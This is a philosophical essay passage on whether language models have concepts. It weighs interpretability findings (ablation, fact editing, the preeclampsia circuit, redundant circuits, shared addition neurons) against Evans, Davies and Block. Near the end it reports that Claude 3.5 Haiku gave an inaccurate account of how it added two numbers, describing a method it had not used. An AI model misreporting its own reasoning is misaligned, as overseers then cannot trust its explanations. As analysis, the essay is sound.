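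Steering doesn't remove the doubt. In the three-neuron example, raising the activation by 6.6 along (0.6, 0, 0.8) also raises it by 6.6 × 0.64, or about 4.2, along (0, 0.6, 0.8), because the two directions overlap. If the later layers responded only to (0, 0.6, 0.8), an experimenter who pushed along (0.6, 0, 0.8) would still change the output, and might wrongly conclude that the network used (0.6, 0, 0.8). Yetman recommends a check proposed by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in which researchers change the activation to alter one property and then test whether the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. This is useful, but it only rules out alternatives that someone has thought to probe for.

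This worry has less force if, as Williams and colleagues suggest, a network has no single correct set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which of these are an animal's real parts. Researchers can likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them explain, predict and control what the network does. This is a good defence of using features in research, but it is less help to someone who says that a model has a concept by having a certain feature. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for the bridge, and a finer one has separate features for the bridge as a landmark and as a road. Both dictionaries may be useful, but it is unclear whether the model has one concept of the bridge or two. On Shea's way of counting, it has one if both finer features give access to the same stored information. To find out, researchers would have to trace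 what each feature connects to in the rest of the model.

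## Features as realizers of a system's abilities

One can also answer the objection while accepting Evans's view that having a concept is having an ability. The question is then why some systems have the ability and others don't. If Maria can think of things as orange and a stone can't, something about Maria must account for the difference. Features may partly account for such abilities in a language model, even if no feature is a concept.

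When a system has an ability in virtue of some lower-level state or mechanism, philosophers call that state or mechanism the ability's realizer. The same ability can have different realizers. A pendulum clock keeps time with a swinging weight and toothed wheels, while a quartz watch uses a vibrating crystal and a counting circuit. Causes normally come before their effects, as the clockmaker's work came before the clock's ability to keep time. The pendulum and wheels are what that ability now consists in, so they aren't its cause in the usual sense. A realizer also needn't be a vehicle of representation, since a pendulum helps a clock keep time without standing for anything.

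In 1981 the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker distinguished core realizers from total realizers. In a smoke alarm, the core realizer of the ability to warn people of smoke is the sensor, the part that changes when smoke arrives. The total realizer also includes the battery, the siren and the wires between them. If the sensor were removed from the alarm, it would still respond to smoke but would warn nobody, so only the total realizer is enough for the ability.

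The bridge feature is at most a core realizer of Claude 3 Sonnet's ability to think about the Golden Gate Bridge. The total realizer also includes the earlier layers, which activate the feature when a text is about the bridge, and the later layers, which use it to produce answers. The unit in the email program might have responded to the bridge just as reliably, but the rest of that program could use the response only to attach maps.

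### Evans's hundred-sentence language

Evans connected a speaker's abilities to inner states in a 1981 paper on what people know when they understand a language. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. For example, the name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, and the predicate "F" means bald and "G" means happy. Each sentence combines one name with one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences.

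Two speakers might understand all 100 and agree about what each one means. Suppose the first learned them one by one, like entries in a phrasebook, and has a separate disposition for each. The second has one state for each word, 20 in all, and puts them together by a rule. If we only ask what the sentences mean, we get the same answers from both speakers. The differences appear when something changes:

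| | First speaker | Second speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Inner states | 100, one for each sentence | 20, one for each word |
| Sentences lost with one state | 1 | 10 |
| Sentences lost with one name and one predicate | not applicable | 19 |
| Sentences gained with one new name | 1 at a time | 10 together |

In *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, Wright (1986) quotes Evans's condition for being like the second speaker. Two of the speaker's 20 states must help cause the response to each sentence, and each state must be involved in the responses to ten sentences. Evans meant this literally. He thought of a disposition as an underlying state that produces behaviour, not just a pattern in that behaviour.

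He also described evidence that would favour one account over the other. One kind comes from learning. The second speaker can understand a new sentence after meeting its two words in other sentences. Another kind comes from forgetting, disease and injury. If a speaker who loses one sentence tends to lose all the others that share a word with it, that suggests one state per word. Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from 100, and all ten share a word in only 20 of them, so if an injury erased ten of the first speaker's sentences at random, the odds against their sharing a word would be about 870 billion to one.

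This is in effect an ablation test, although an interpretability researcher can remove a component and see which performances fail together, whereas a neurologist usually has to wait for an injury. The example makes it hard to cite Evans to show that a network's inner workings have no bearing on its concepts. He thought that saying someone understands the names and predicates separately makes a claim about the causes of what they do, and that a satisfactory account of their neurophysiology would settle whether the claim was true. Evans was writing about knowledge of a language, which he distinguished from ordinary belief, but the strong form of the generality constraint also requires separate abilities that explain why a thinker can recombine their thoughts.

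Wright thinks Evans was wrong to defer to neurophysiology, because evidence about how abilities are learned and lost would determine which neurophysiological theory to accept. The same holds for neural networks. Researchers can inspect every number in a model, but they still need to know which performances are learned or lost together before they can tell which numbers belong to one mechanism.

Wright also notices that a theory of the language needs 21 axioms, one for each word and one for how names and predicates combine, but Evans gave the speaker only 20 states. If the axioms merely describe dispositions, the rule of combination seems to have nothing left to describe, yet the theory would be useless without it. The distinction between core and total realizers offers a solution. The state for "a" is a core realizer of the speaker's ability to understand that name, while whatever combines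 names and predicates belongs to the total realizer of all 20 abilities, so damage to it would leave the speaker unable to understand any of the 100 sentences.

The same distinction helps answer another of Wright's complaints, that Evans explained knowing a name in terms of knowing predicates, and knowing a predicate in terms of knowing names. This looks circular as a definition, but we should expect it in a description of realizers, because the state for "a" would produce no judgement about any sentence if the speaker had no states for predicates.

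Wright's most serious objection is that Evans's evidence is about causes, not meanings. Someone could describe the speaker with a plain list of 100 sentence meanings and add that a single physical state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains "a". This description would fit all the facts about learning and loss without attributing to the speaker any knowledge that "a" refers to John. Similarly, if ablating a feature damages a model's answers to every question about the Golden Gate Bridge, those answers have a common cause, but we would need further evidence that the cause represents the bridge. This may not matter much for the reply considered here, because a realizer only has to give the system an ability, and it can do so whether or not it represents anything.

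Patterns of loss can also mislead. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case invented by the philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's proposal. A speaker stores the meanings of all 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need two kinds of nutrient. If one nutrient reaches the cells row by row and the other column by column, blocking the supply to one row or column will wipe out ten sentences that share a word. The speaker then loses language in the same pattern as Evans's second speaker, even though each sentence's meaning is stored separately.

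According to Davies, the problem is that the supply of nutrients is not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he added a test of revision. Suppose both speakers learn that "a" refers to Harry, not John. The speaker with one state per word has to change only one state to understand ten sentences differently, while the speaker with the grid has to rewrite ten cells. An objection in the blog post is that this test may not be enough, because someone might invent another mechanism that also imitates the pattern of revision. That may be possible, but the mechanism would have to change all ten meanings correctly rather than just delete them, which is much harder to do by accident.

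### Davies's argument and Budding's reply

Davies also argued that thought itself, and not only understanding a language, depends on inner states with a common structure. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* he starts from the everyday idea that people have concepts and use them to draw inferences. Fodor had joked about a conservative aunt who would sooner accept connectionism, the attempt to model the mind with networks of simple units, than a language of thought. Davies (2004), in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge*, recalls giving her an argument for a language of thought that hardly depends on experiments. In outline, it runs as follows:

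1. Someone who has the concept of being orange is disposed to make certain inferences, such as from "the bridge is orange" to "the bridge is coloured", and from "the cat is orange" to "the cat is coloured".
2. If these inferences are exercises of a single concept, they have a common cause in the thinker.
3. That common cause can operate only if the inner states behind the thoughts about the bridge and the cat share some physical property that sets it off.
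4. So all the thinker's thoughts about orange things involve inner states with a common property, which works much as a word does in a sentence.

Davies called a process causally systematic if a single component is responsible for all the steps that fit a given pattern. He derived something like Fodor's symbols from what it is to have a concept, whereas Fodor offered them as the best explanation of how people think.

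The argument depends mostly on the second step. Like the strong form of the generality constraint, this step excludes a thinker who has a separate disposition for each kind of thing, which seems right. But it also means that neuroscientists could, at least in principle, discover that nobody has ever had a concept. Davies recognized this and discussed whether the success of connectionism would threaten our everyday view of ourselves as thinkers. Readers who find that possibility absurd have a reason to doubt the second step, but those who find it merely unlikely can accept the step and expect to find the common causes.

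Davies doubted that neural networks have tacit knowledge of rules, which is knowledge that guides what a system does without being written down in it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions for such knowledge. First, the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. Second, its processing must be causally systematic. Third, inputs that are alike in meaning must share a property that leads the system to process them in the same way. Davies thought that networks fail the third condition because they spread each item over many units and represent it slightly differently in each context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee", so nothing guarantees that the two will set off the same mechanism.

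Budding replies that the third condition is too strict. In a language model, inputs with similar meanings produce vectors that are close together but seldom identical, and she argues that this closeness can play the role that Davies gave to a shared property. This is plausible, but closeness alone isn't enough, because a network can send neighbouring vectors along different paths. Budding acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that similar inputs take the same path, and relies on experiments in which researchers intervene on a model.

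Her main example is a 2022 study by Meng and colleagues. To find where a language model retrieves a fact, they disrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored the original activations piece by piece until the right answer came back. Certain blocks in the middle layers mattered most. The researchers then altered the weights in such a block so that the model would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". In most cases the change carried over to other phrasings and did not affect unrelated facts. After an edit that placed the tower in Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it pass the Brandenburg Gate.

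Budding takes these results as preliminary evidence that some language models are causally systematic, and so have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. She points out that if a network had memorised each sentence separately, changing its response to one wording would not change its responses to the others. The result is stronger evidence than an ablation would be, because it resembles Davies's test of revision. Cutting off a supply of nutrients could make a speaker forget where the tower is, but it would not make them give directions past the Brandenburg Gate.

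Budding mentions two reasons for caution. Some edits failed to carry over to other wordings or affected facts they should have left alone. When Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits in other places often worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the fact there. Budding also doesn't claim that tacit knowledge is knowledge in any fuller sense. The edited block links a tower to a city, which is a small part of what someone with the concept of the Eiffel Tower can think about it. But her argument removes one reason for denying that language models have concepts, namely that their workings contain no common causes at all.

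### The preeclampsia experiment

Researchers can also look for an inner state that explains how a model gets from one thought to another. Queloz and Beckmann's *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses an experiment that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to complete a sentence naming the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and its second was "proteinuria" (too much protein in the urine).

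Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. A doctor would recognise the condition from the symptoms and then recall what else it causes. But the model might have reached its answer without any diagnosis, if texts that mention pregnancy and high blood pressure also tend to mention disturbed vision. The word "preeclampsia" didn't appear in the prompt, so the researchers looked for a representation of it inside the model.

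The researchers used a second network, called a transcoder, which approximates the model's computation with units that are easier to interpret. They then graphed which features had raised or lowered the activation of others. Features for the patient's condition, above all her pregnancy and then her blood pressure, raised a group of features for preeclampsia. These in turn raised features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including the two the model gave as answers. The patient's symptoms also raised features for an alternative diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

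The researchers then inhibited the preeclampsia features. The features for its other symptoms stopped activating, and the model's most likely answer changed to "decreased appetite", a common sign of the rival diagnosis. A doctor might reach the same answer after ruling out preeclampsia, so the rest of the model was still working and had switched to the other diagnosis. An intervention that merely damaged the model might have produced any answer, or nonsense.

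The experiment is good evidence that in this case the model got from the symptoms to its answer through a state connected with preeclampsia. This is a fact about how the whole model did something, and such facts are relevant to whether someone has a concept. A person who infers a disease from a set of symptoms, and then infers a symptom nobody has mentioned from the disease, is using the concept of that disease. If the preeclampsia features help enable the model to do this, they are part of the ability's realizer.

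But an ability covers many cases, and the researchers tested only one. This is like removing one of the states in a speaker of Evans's language and finding that a single sentence is affected. The first speaker's states would pass that test just as well as the second speaker's. The researchers didn't find out whether the model uses the same features to explain what causes preeclampsia, say how doctors treat it, or deny that a particular patient has it. Queloz and Beckmann therefore conclude that a single inference supports only local trust, meaning trust in the model's answers to this type of question about this type of case.

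The researchers stressed the limits of their study. They described it as a single, brief case study, and they had chosen a textbook case. Their graph left out many active features, and they used "the preeclampsia feature" as a label for several features with similar roles. In another example, about a man with fatigue and breathlessness, the model proposed asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed one diagnosis against another.

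Evans's language suggests a better test. Researchers could choose ten diseases and ask the model the same ten questions about each, such as what causes it, how doctors treat it and whom it usually affects. If they inhibited the features for preeclampsia, the ten answers about preeclampsia should get worse and the other 90 answers should mostly stay the same. If they found a feature for being the cause of a disease, inhibiting it should affect one answer about each disease. An edit that made the model represent preeclampsia as something different would be even more informative, because the ten answers about preeclampsia should then change together in a way that makes sense.

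Researchers have already found a fairly general mechanism for addition in a language model. Queloz and Beckmann report work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) on Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" The model turns June into the number 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later turns 14 into February. It does the addition with 28 neurons in a single layer, and uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours of the day. So adding months and adding hours have a common cause in the model, even though months repeat every twelve and might be expected to have a separate mechanism. This is much better evidence of a general ability to add than any number of correct answers about months would be.

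### Enabling and constituting

Hornsby and McDowell can accept all of these findings and still deny that they show what having a concept is. Miguens (2010), in *A crítica de Mcdowell à concepção dennettiana da percepção*, explains McDowell's distinction between enabling explanations, which show what makes it causally possible for a creature to have a mind, and constitutive explanations, which show what having a mind is. McDowell thinks that Dennett's models of the brain's parts offer enabling explanations, which Dennett mistakenly treats as constitutive.

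The difference between a realizer and a mere enabling condition is clear in extreme cases. Maria can't think about the bridge without oxygen, but no one would study oxygen to learn what thinking about a bridge is. Ablation alone doesn't separate the two, since removing either one stops the performance. The pattern of losses helps somewhat. Evans's second speaker would lose all 100 sentences without oxygen, but only ten without the state for "a". McDowell could answer that some enabling conditions are narrower than others, as the grid with its nutrients shows.

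Functionalists would ask what a description of the total realizer leaves out. An exact copy of a clock would keep time, and it would be strange to insist that its parts only enabled it to do so. Thoughts about particular things are a harder case. Arguably, an exact copy of Maria's brain in a world without the Golden Gate Bridge could not think about that bridge. Evans would have agreed, since he held that such thoughts depend on relations to their objects. A functionalist can respond by counting Maria's relations to the bridge as part of the total realizer. The total realizer of Claude's ability would then include whatever connects its training texts to the real bridge, and nobody could find that connection by examining activations alone.

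McDowell's position leaves more room for research on mechanisms than the word "enabling" suggests. In a passage that Miguens quotes, he grants that any competence would be mysterious without some interestingly structured mechanism inside the creature, and that we couldn't make sense of an animal's dealings with the world if we found only uniform jelly inside it. If so, finding the right sort of structure would count in favour of a creature's having the competence, and finding jelly would count against it.

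Davies took a middle position, which he called interaction without reduction. We can infer facts about a person's inner workings from facts about the person, as he does when he argues from concepts to common causes. But we find gaps when we try to explain what it is to be a thinker using only facts about mechanisms. This seems a reasonable view of the present evidence. If having a concept requires a common cause, then looking for one tests whether a model has the concept, and failing to find one would be evidence that it doesn't. But finding one would not show that the model met all the other requirements, whatever they are.

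### Block's lookup table

Interpretationists object that nobody needs to find an inner state that realizes a system's concepts, because a system has beliefs whenever ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, counts Dennett among those who defend everyday psychology by denying that it describes the inner causes of behaviour. One attraction of this view is that it removes the threat, raised by Davies's argument, that a discovery about the brain could show that people had never had concepts.

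The standard counterexample comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who published it in 1981, the same year as Evans's paper. He imagined a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length in its memory. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. Its answers could be as good as Maria's, but it only looks them up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that the intelligence it seems to have is really that of its programmers.

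Evans's first speaker is a small version of Block's machine that stores 100 entries instead of every possible conversation. Both cases suggest that two systems can behave alike even though only one has the abilities its behaviour seems to show. Budding cites Block to make a similar point, that networks can conform to the same rules by very different means.

One answer, which Dennett favoured, is that nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a judge has 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, and the conversation lasts 30 turns. The machine then needs a reply for each of 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So if a real system does well in long and varied conversations, we can be sure it isn't looking up whole conversations, and interpretationists can keep using behaviour as their guide. This didn't trouble Block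 much, because his target was a claim about what thinking is, and a machine that is possible in principle can show that sensible behaviour and thought are different things even if nobody could build it.

Interpretationists can instead accept the machine as a thinker. If the best way to predict what it will type is to suppose that it believes the Golden Gate Bridge is orange, then on their view it does believe this, however oddly it is built. This is consistent, but hard to believe. We can explain why the machine's answers make sense by supposing that its programmers had beliefs, without supposing that the machine has any. Nobody thinks that a recording of Maria reading out her opinions has opinions, though it makes sense for the same reason.

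Interpretationists have a better answer, which is to consider more behaviour. Block's machine cannot reply after the hour is up. Evans's first speaker, on hearing an eleventh name in one sentence, would not understand the nine sentences that combine it with the other predicates. Interpretationists can say that the behaviour that shows a concept includes handling new cases, which the lookup table cannot do. This answers Evans's small case, where Dennett's point about size doesn't help because anyone could store 100 sentences. It works less well against Block's large one, because for any test of fixed length, Block could describe a bigger table that would pass it, even if the judge taught the machine a new word during the test.

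The remaining option is to say that sensible behaviour is enough unless it comes from looking up stored answers. That seems right about the machine, but it gives up the claim that behaviour suffices, and someone now has to look inside the system to find out how it works.

A language model with a trillion parameters couldn't store 10⁹⁰ replies, so no existing model is a lookup table for conversations. A model can still work like one for particular questions, if the same question and answer occurred often enough in its training texts. Queloz and Beckmann describe a small network that seems to have switched from looking up answers to calculating them. Researchers trained it on addition in which the numbers start again from zero after a certain point, as hours do on a clock. At first it appeared to memorise the examples, but after someone left it training while they were on holiday, it gave correct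 answers to sums it had never seen. Other researchers later found that such networks represent each number as an angle and add the angles, so that the numbers start again automatically after a full turn.

The network answered the sums it was trained on correctly both before and after the change. An interpretationist can fairly point out that its behaviour on new sums revealed the difference, without anyone looking inside. That was possible because the researchers knew which sums they had held back. It is much harder to be sure that a question is new to a commercial model, whose training texts may include most of the questions people think to ask about preeclampsia or the Golden Gate Bridge.

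## When many mechanisms carry one concept

The idea that a feature carries a concept, or helps to realize an ability, is simplest when only one feature is involved. Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models seldom work this way. They describe models as "polyphonic", meaning that a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms that vary in reliability and may complement, duplicate or override one another. The term echoes Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, in which many independent voices speak and no single authorial view governs them.

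They compare a model to a jury that works in relays. Each morning a new panel arrives, reads the notes earlier panels left on a large table, adds its own and goes home. Some jurors have useful expertise, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, and if a few jurors had stayed at home, others would have done their work. On the last day the jury gives a single verdict, although no juror grasped the whole case.

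In a language model, each panel corresponds to a layer, and the verdict corresponds to the next token. The table is the residual stream, a running total of activations that every layer reads and adds to, and the notes on it are features. Some jurors select material, as attention heads do when they copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Others work on what they find, as a layer's neurons do. A circuit is like a group of jurors who carry out one procedure over several days. The comparison captures this division of labour well, but it doesn't require attention heads to have concepts, as jurors do.

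### Groups of features and parallel routes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) manually grouped the features behind the preeclampsia diagnosis. Some of these features responded most to the word "preeclampsia", some to its symptoms and others to any discussion of the condition.

The researchers did the same for Texas when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated a group of features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital. The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

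So a group of features can do what one representation was supposed to do. But the researchers formed the group using their own concept of Texas. If a model has a concept by having a certain vehicle, we can't identify that vehicle just by collecting the features a person would classify under the concept. Lindsey and colleagues partly address this worry, because they chose the groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, and the swap could have failed. The evidence would be stronger if later layers responded to each member of the group in much the same way.

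The same model adds 36 and 59 by two routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses a memorised table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. Queloz and Beckmann call this compositional polyphony, because the answer needs several contributions and none is enough alone. They use "realisational polyphony" for cases where a model has several circuits that can each do the task alone.

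### Backups and repeated searches

Much of the evidence for alternative circuits comes from one small task. Given "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a circuit that includes three main attention heads for copying the right name. Knocking out all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 5 per cent, because other heads compensated.

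*MURANO* (2026) reports a replication in which removing the three heads had no harmful effect. The average gap between the model's scores for the two names rose from 3.484 to 3.520, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 before the ablation and 34 to 1 after. Yet in the intact model, these heads directed 81, 74 and 46 per cent of their attention from the final token to the right name. Someone who relied only on the ablation would conclude that the heads did nothing.

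Larger models also compensate when parts are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers one at a time from a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, changes later in the network compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss. Another attention layer often contributed more than before, and neurons that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar repair in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes overcompensated.

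Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that GPT-2 has several circuits for the John and Mary task that are all active in normal use, whereas a backup might do nothing until something breaks. They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each less than 4 per cent of the network's total. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. The circuits from twenty searches used 7,382 different connections in total, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit.

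Queloz and Beckmann see this as the clearest challenge to the idea that a model's understanding is located in one privileged place. Some of the other results are less favourable to their view. A core of 11 shared connections gave the right answer over 90 per cent of the time on its own, and three of those connections alone did so 86.7 per cent of the time. In the full model, removing any one of the three left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or more, but removing any two cut it to about 31 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the names. The small core as a whole therefore mattered a great deal, even though no single connection was necessary. Chen and colleagues reply that when they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that avoided all three connections.

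The core also includes an attention head that, on the evidence in *MURANO*, normally pushes the model away from the right name. A component's contribution evidently depends on which other components are active.

Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to continue a repeated sequence, such as completing "A B C D A B C" with "D". The circuits differed depending on whether the tokens were common or rare. But connections that seemed specific to rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished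 the two.

A search that discards most of a network's connections may produce different partial descriptions of the same mechanism, just as two sketches of one face may share few pencil strokes. Low overlap alone therefore can't show how many mechanisms a model has. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues, who studied a different task.

Circuits for different tasks can also overlap where one might not expect it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that one search method, applied to Gemma-2 models, found circuits for different tasks that shared 62 to 100 per cent of their components. The circuits for Boolean logic and for the John and Mary task were identical. The components were coarse enough that they may contain finer parts with separate functions, but a list of components would not show which ability they realized.

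### The shared addition circuit

The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for many kinds of addition are much closer to what Evans had in mind. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that these neurons make up only about 0.2 per cent of their layer, and that ablating them cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. When they instead ablated all the other neurons in the layer, accuracy fell only to 86 per cent.

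To test whether questions about months share a mechanism with ordinary sums, the researchers copied part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", which is eight months after June. They also copied state from questions about months into ordinary sums. Even when the model had given the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the copied state produced the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 per cent of cases. The model could often add the numbers but failed to turn the total into a month, so a wrong month was poor evidence that it couldn't add.

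Yet this compact mechanism is itself made up of several groups of neurons, each tracking the total on a cycle of a different length (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100). Suppose the model is asked what time it will be four hours after 18:00. On a cycle of 20, the total of 22 looks the same as 2, 42, 62 or 82. On a cycle of 50, it looks the same as 72, so only 22 fits both cycles. When the researchers ablated just the two neurons that track whether a total is odd or even, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

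The study covers one model and leaves out questions such as which month comes four months before July. But it shows that a polyphonic mechanism can still be the common cause of many performances.

### Two fallacies

Queloz and Beckmann think polyphony makes two familiar inferences unsafe. Both concern what they call sound circuitry, which is roughly a set of features and connections that matches the structure of a subject well enough to give reliable answers about it. They call one of the inferences the localisation fallacy:

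1. In some cases, a model performs a task using a sound circuit.
2. In other cases, that circuit is idle.
3. So in those other cases, no sound circuit underlies the performance.
4. So the model does not understand the subject in those cases, and perhaps does not understand it at all.

Step 3 follows only if the model has no other sound circuit for the task. Similarly, if the bridge feature is inactive while a model correctly answers a question about the Golden Gate Bridge, it doesn't follow that the model isn't using the concept of the bridge, because other features might be carrying it.

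However, Evans and Davies had a reason to expect a common cause behind the uses of one concept, so looking for one isn't simply a prejudice in favour of tidy mechanisms. Evans's language of ten names and ten predicates helps show how much redundancy they could accept. Suppose a speaker has two states for the name "a", which refers to John, and either state is enough for understanding all ten sentences that contain the name. The speaker would still understand all ten after losing one state, and would lose them only if both were removed. The duplication is harmless because each state gives the speaker a general ability to think of John.

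Suppose another speaker has one state for five of those sentences and an unrelated state for the other five. This speaker understands the same sentences but has two narrow abilities to think of John rather than a general one. If the speaker learned an eleventh predicate, we couldn't be sure either state would combine with it. Queloz and Beckmann allow a model to understand a subject by using different circuitry in different cases, so they seem to count both speakers as understanding the name. Evans would count only the speaker with the duplicates. On his view, a model might lack a concept if it relies on a patchwork of circuits with nothing in common, but an idle circuit doesn't show that the concept is missing.

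The other inference is the heuristic exclusion fallacy:

1. A model's performance depends in part on a crude heuristic.
2. The heuristic would not be sound circuitry by itself.
3. So the performance does not come from sound circuitry.
4. So the performance does not show understanding.

A whole can have an ability that one of its parts lacks. When Claude adds, for example, a rough estimate can't give the exact sum by itself, but it can help to produce it. Functionalists would expect to find such crude parts, because they explain an ability by analysing it into simpler ones. Likewise, a model might connect "orange" and "San Francisco" with the Golden Gate Bridge by mere association and still have the concept of the bridge, if other mechanisms correct the association when it misleads.

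Sometimes nothing corrects a heuristic's errors. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2025 experiment in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The model did well, but it relied on the names of actors who happened to appear mostly in one kind of review. Replacing a name often changed the model's classification. So when researchers find a heuristic, they should break the correlation it depends on and see whether the model still gets the answer right.

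### What becomes of the two replies

On the vehicle view, a symbol for the bridge should recur whenever the model thinks about the bridge. If different features are active on different occasions, a defender can treat them as variants of one symbol, much as a printed "a" and a handwritten "a" are the same letter. This is reasonable if later processing treats the features alike. But if later processing draws on different information for each feature, the model would have more than one concept of the bridge by Shea's way of counting.

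Polyphony is easier to reconcile with the view that features are realizers. A hybrid car can move using its petrol engine, its electric motor or both, but it has a single ability to move. Similarly, the core realizer of a model's ability may be a set of mechanisms that changes from one question to the next. In that case, Davies's common cause, if there is one, may lie where these mechanisms converge, for instance in a state that all of them produce and later layers use.

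Finding a realizer by experiment also becomes harder. To rule out backups, researchers would have to remove features in combination, and 1,000 candidate features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

All this supports the objection to calling features concepts. If many features contribute to thinking about the bridge and the model can do without any one of them, none of them is a good candidate for *the* concept of the bridge. That phrase may instead refer to a unity found only in what the whole model does. Similarly, Dennett's chess computer tended to bring its queen out early, although no part of its program represented this tendency.

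But polyphony weakens the stronger claim that facts about features have no bearing on which concepts a model has. The two speakers with two states for "a" understand the same 100 sentences, and the film-review classifier did well until someone changed the names. Knowing how the parts work together helps greatly in telling a general ability from a patchwork or a shortcut.

The model as a whole may also be less unified than the objection assumes. After giving the answer 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described its method as adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the model had used a different one. Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a case from Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft", and when asked, answered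 that those words don't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the model does have some understanding, since it could explain the scheme and detect the error. That seems right, but for Evans the concept of a rhyme would have to be a single ability that the model exercises in all three tasks. The bad line in the poem gives some reason to doubt that the model has such an ability, although a system that has it could still make a mistake.

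### Whether brains are different

One reply is that human brains are polyphonic too. Structurally different parts of the brain can perform the same function, which lets people keep some abilities after an injury. Neuroscientists call this capacity "degeneracy". If having many mechanisms ruled out having a concept, Maria might have no concept of a bridge either.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that polyphony isn't unique to language models, but they say that a person's capacities, unlike a model's, usually go together well enough for others to rely on them. Someone who can explain how to add can normally add, and can spot a mistake in someone else's sum. They admit that people often overestimate how well they understand familiar mechanisms, and that people rely on outside help for some of this unity. A parent who half remembers Kepler's laws may need pen and paper to work out how they fit together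 before explaining them to a child.

On this answer, coordination matters more than the number of mechanisms, and coordination can improve. In a 2026 study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Venhoff and colleagues compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The base model already had the internal patterns for moves such as planning, checking and backtracking. When the researchers added a simple classifier to choose the next move and adjusted the base model's activations accordingly, most of the performance gap disappeared. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both date from 2024, so their lapses are weak evidence about how well the best models in late 2026 coordinate their capacities.

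## Information held by a part and information available to the whole

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it left out the memorised table of last digits that had helped produce the answer. People often leave out similar steps when they explain their own thinking, and philosophers have long tried to say which states inside a person count as that person's own beliefs.

### Subdoxastic states

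In his 1978 paper *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stephen Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that carry information and contribute to beliefs without being beliefs ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). One of his examples comes from the psychologist Eckhard Hess, who showed men two photographs of the same woman, identical except that a retoucher had enlarged her pupils in one. The men tended to find that photograph more attractive but couldn't say why. Some state in each man must have registered the size of the pupils and influenced his opinion.

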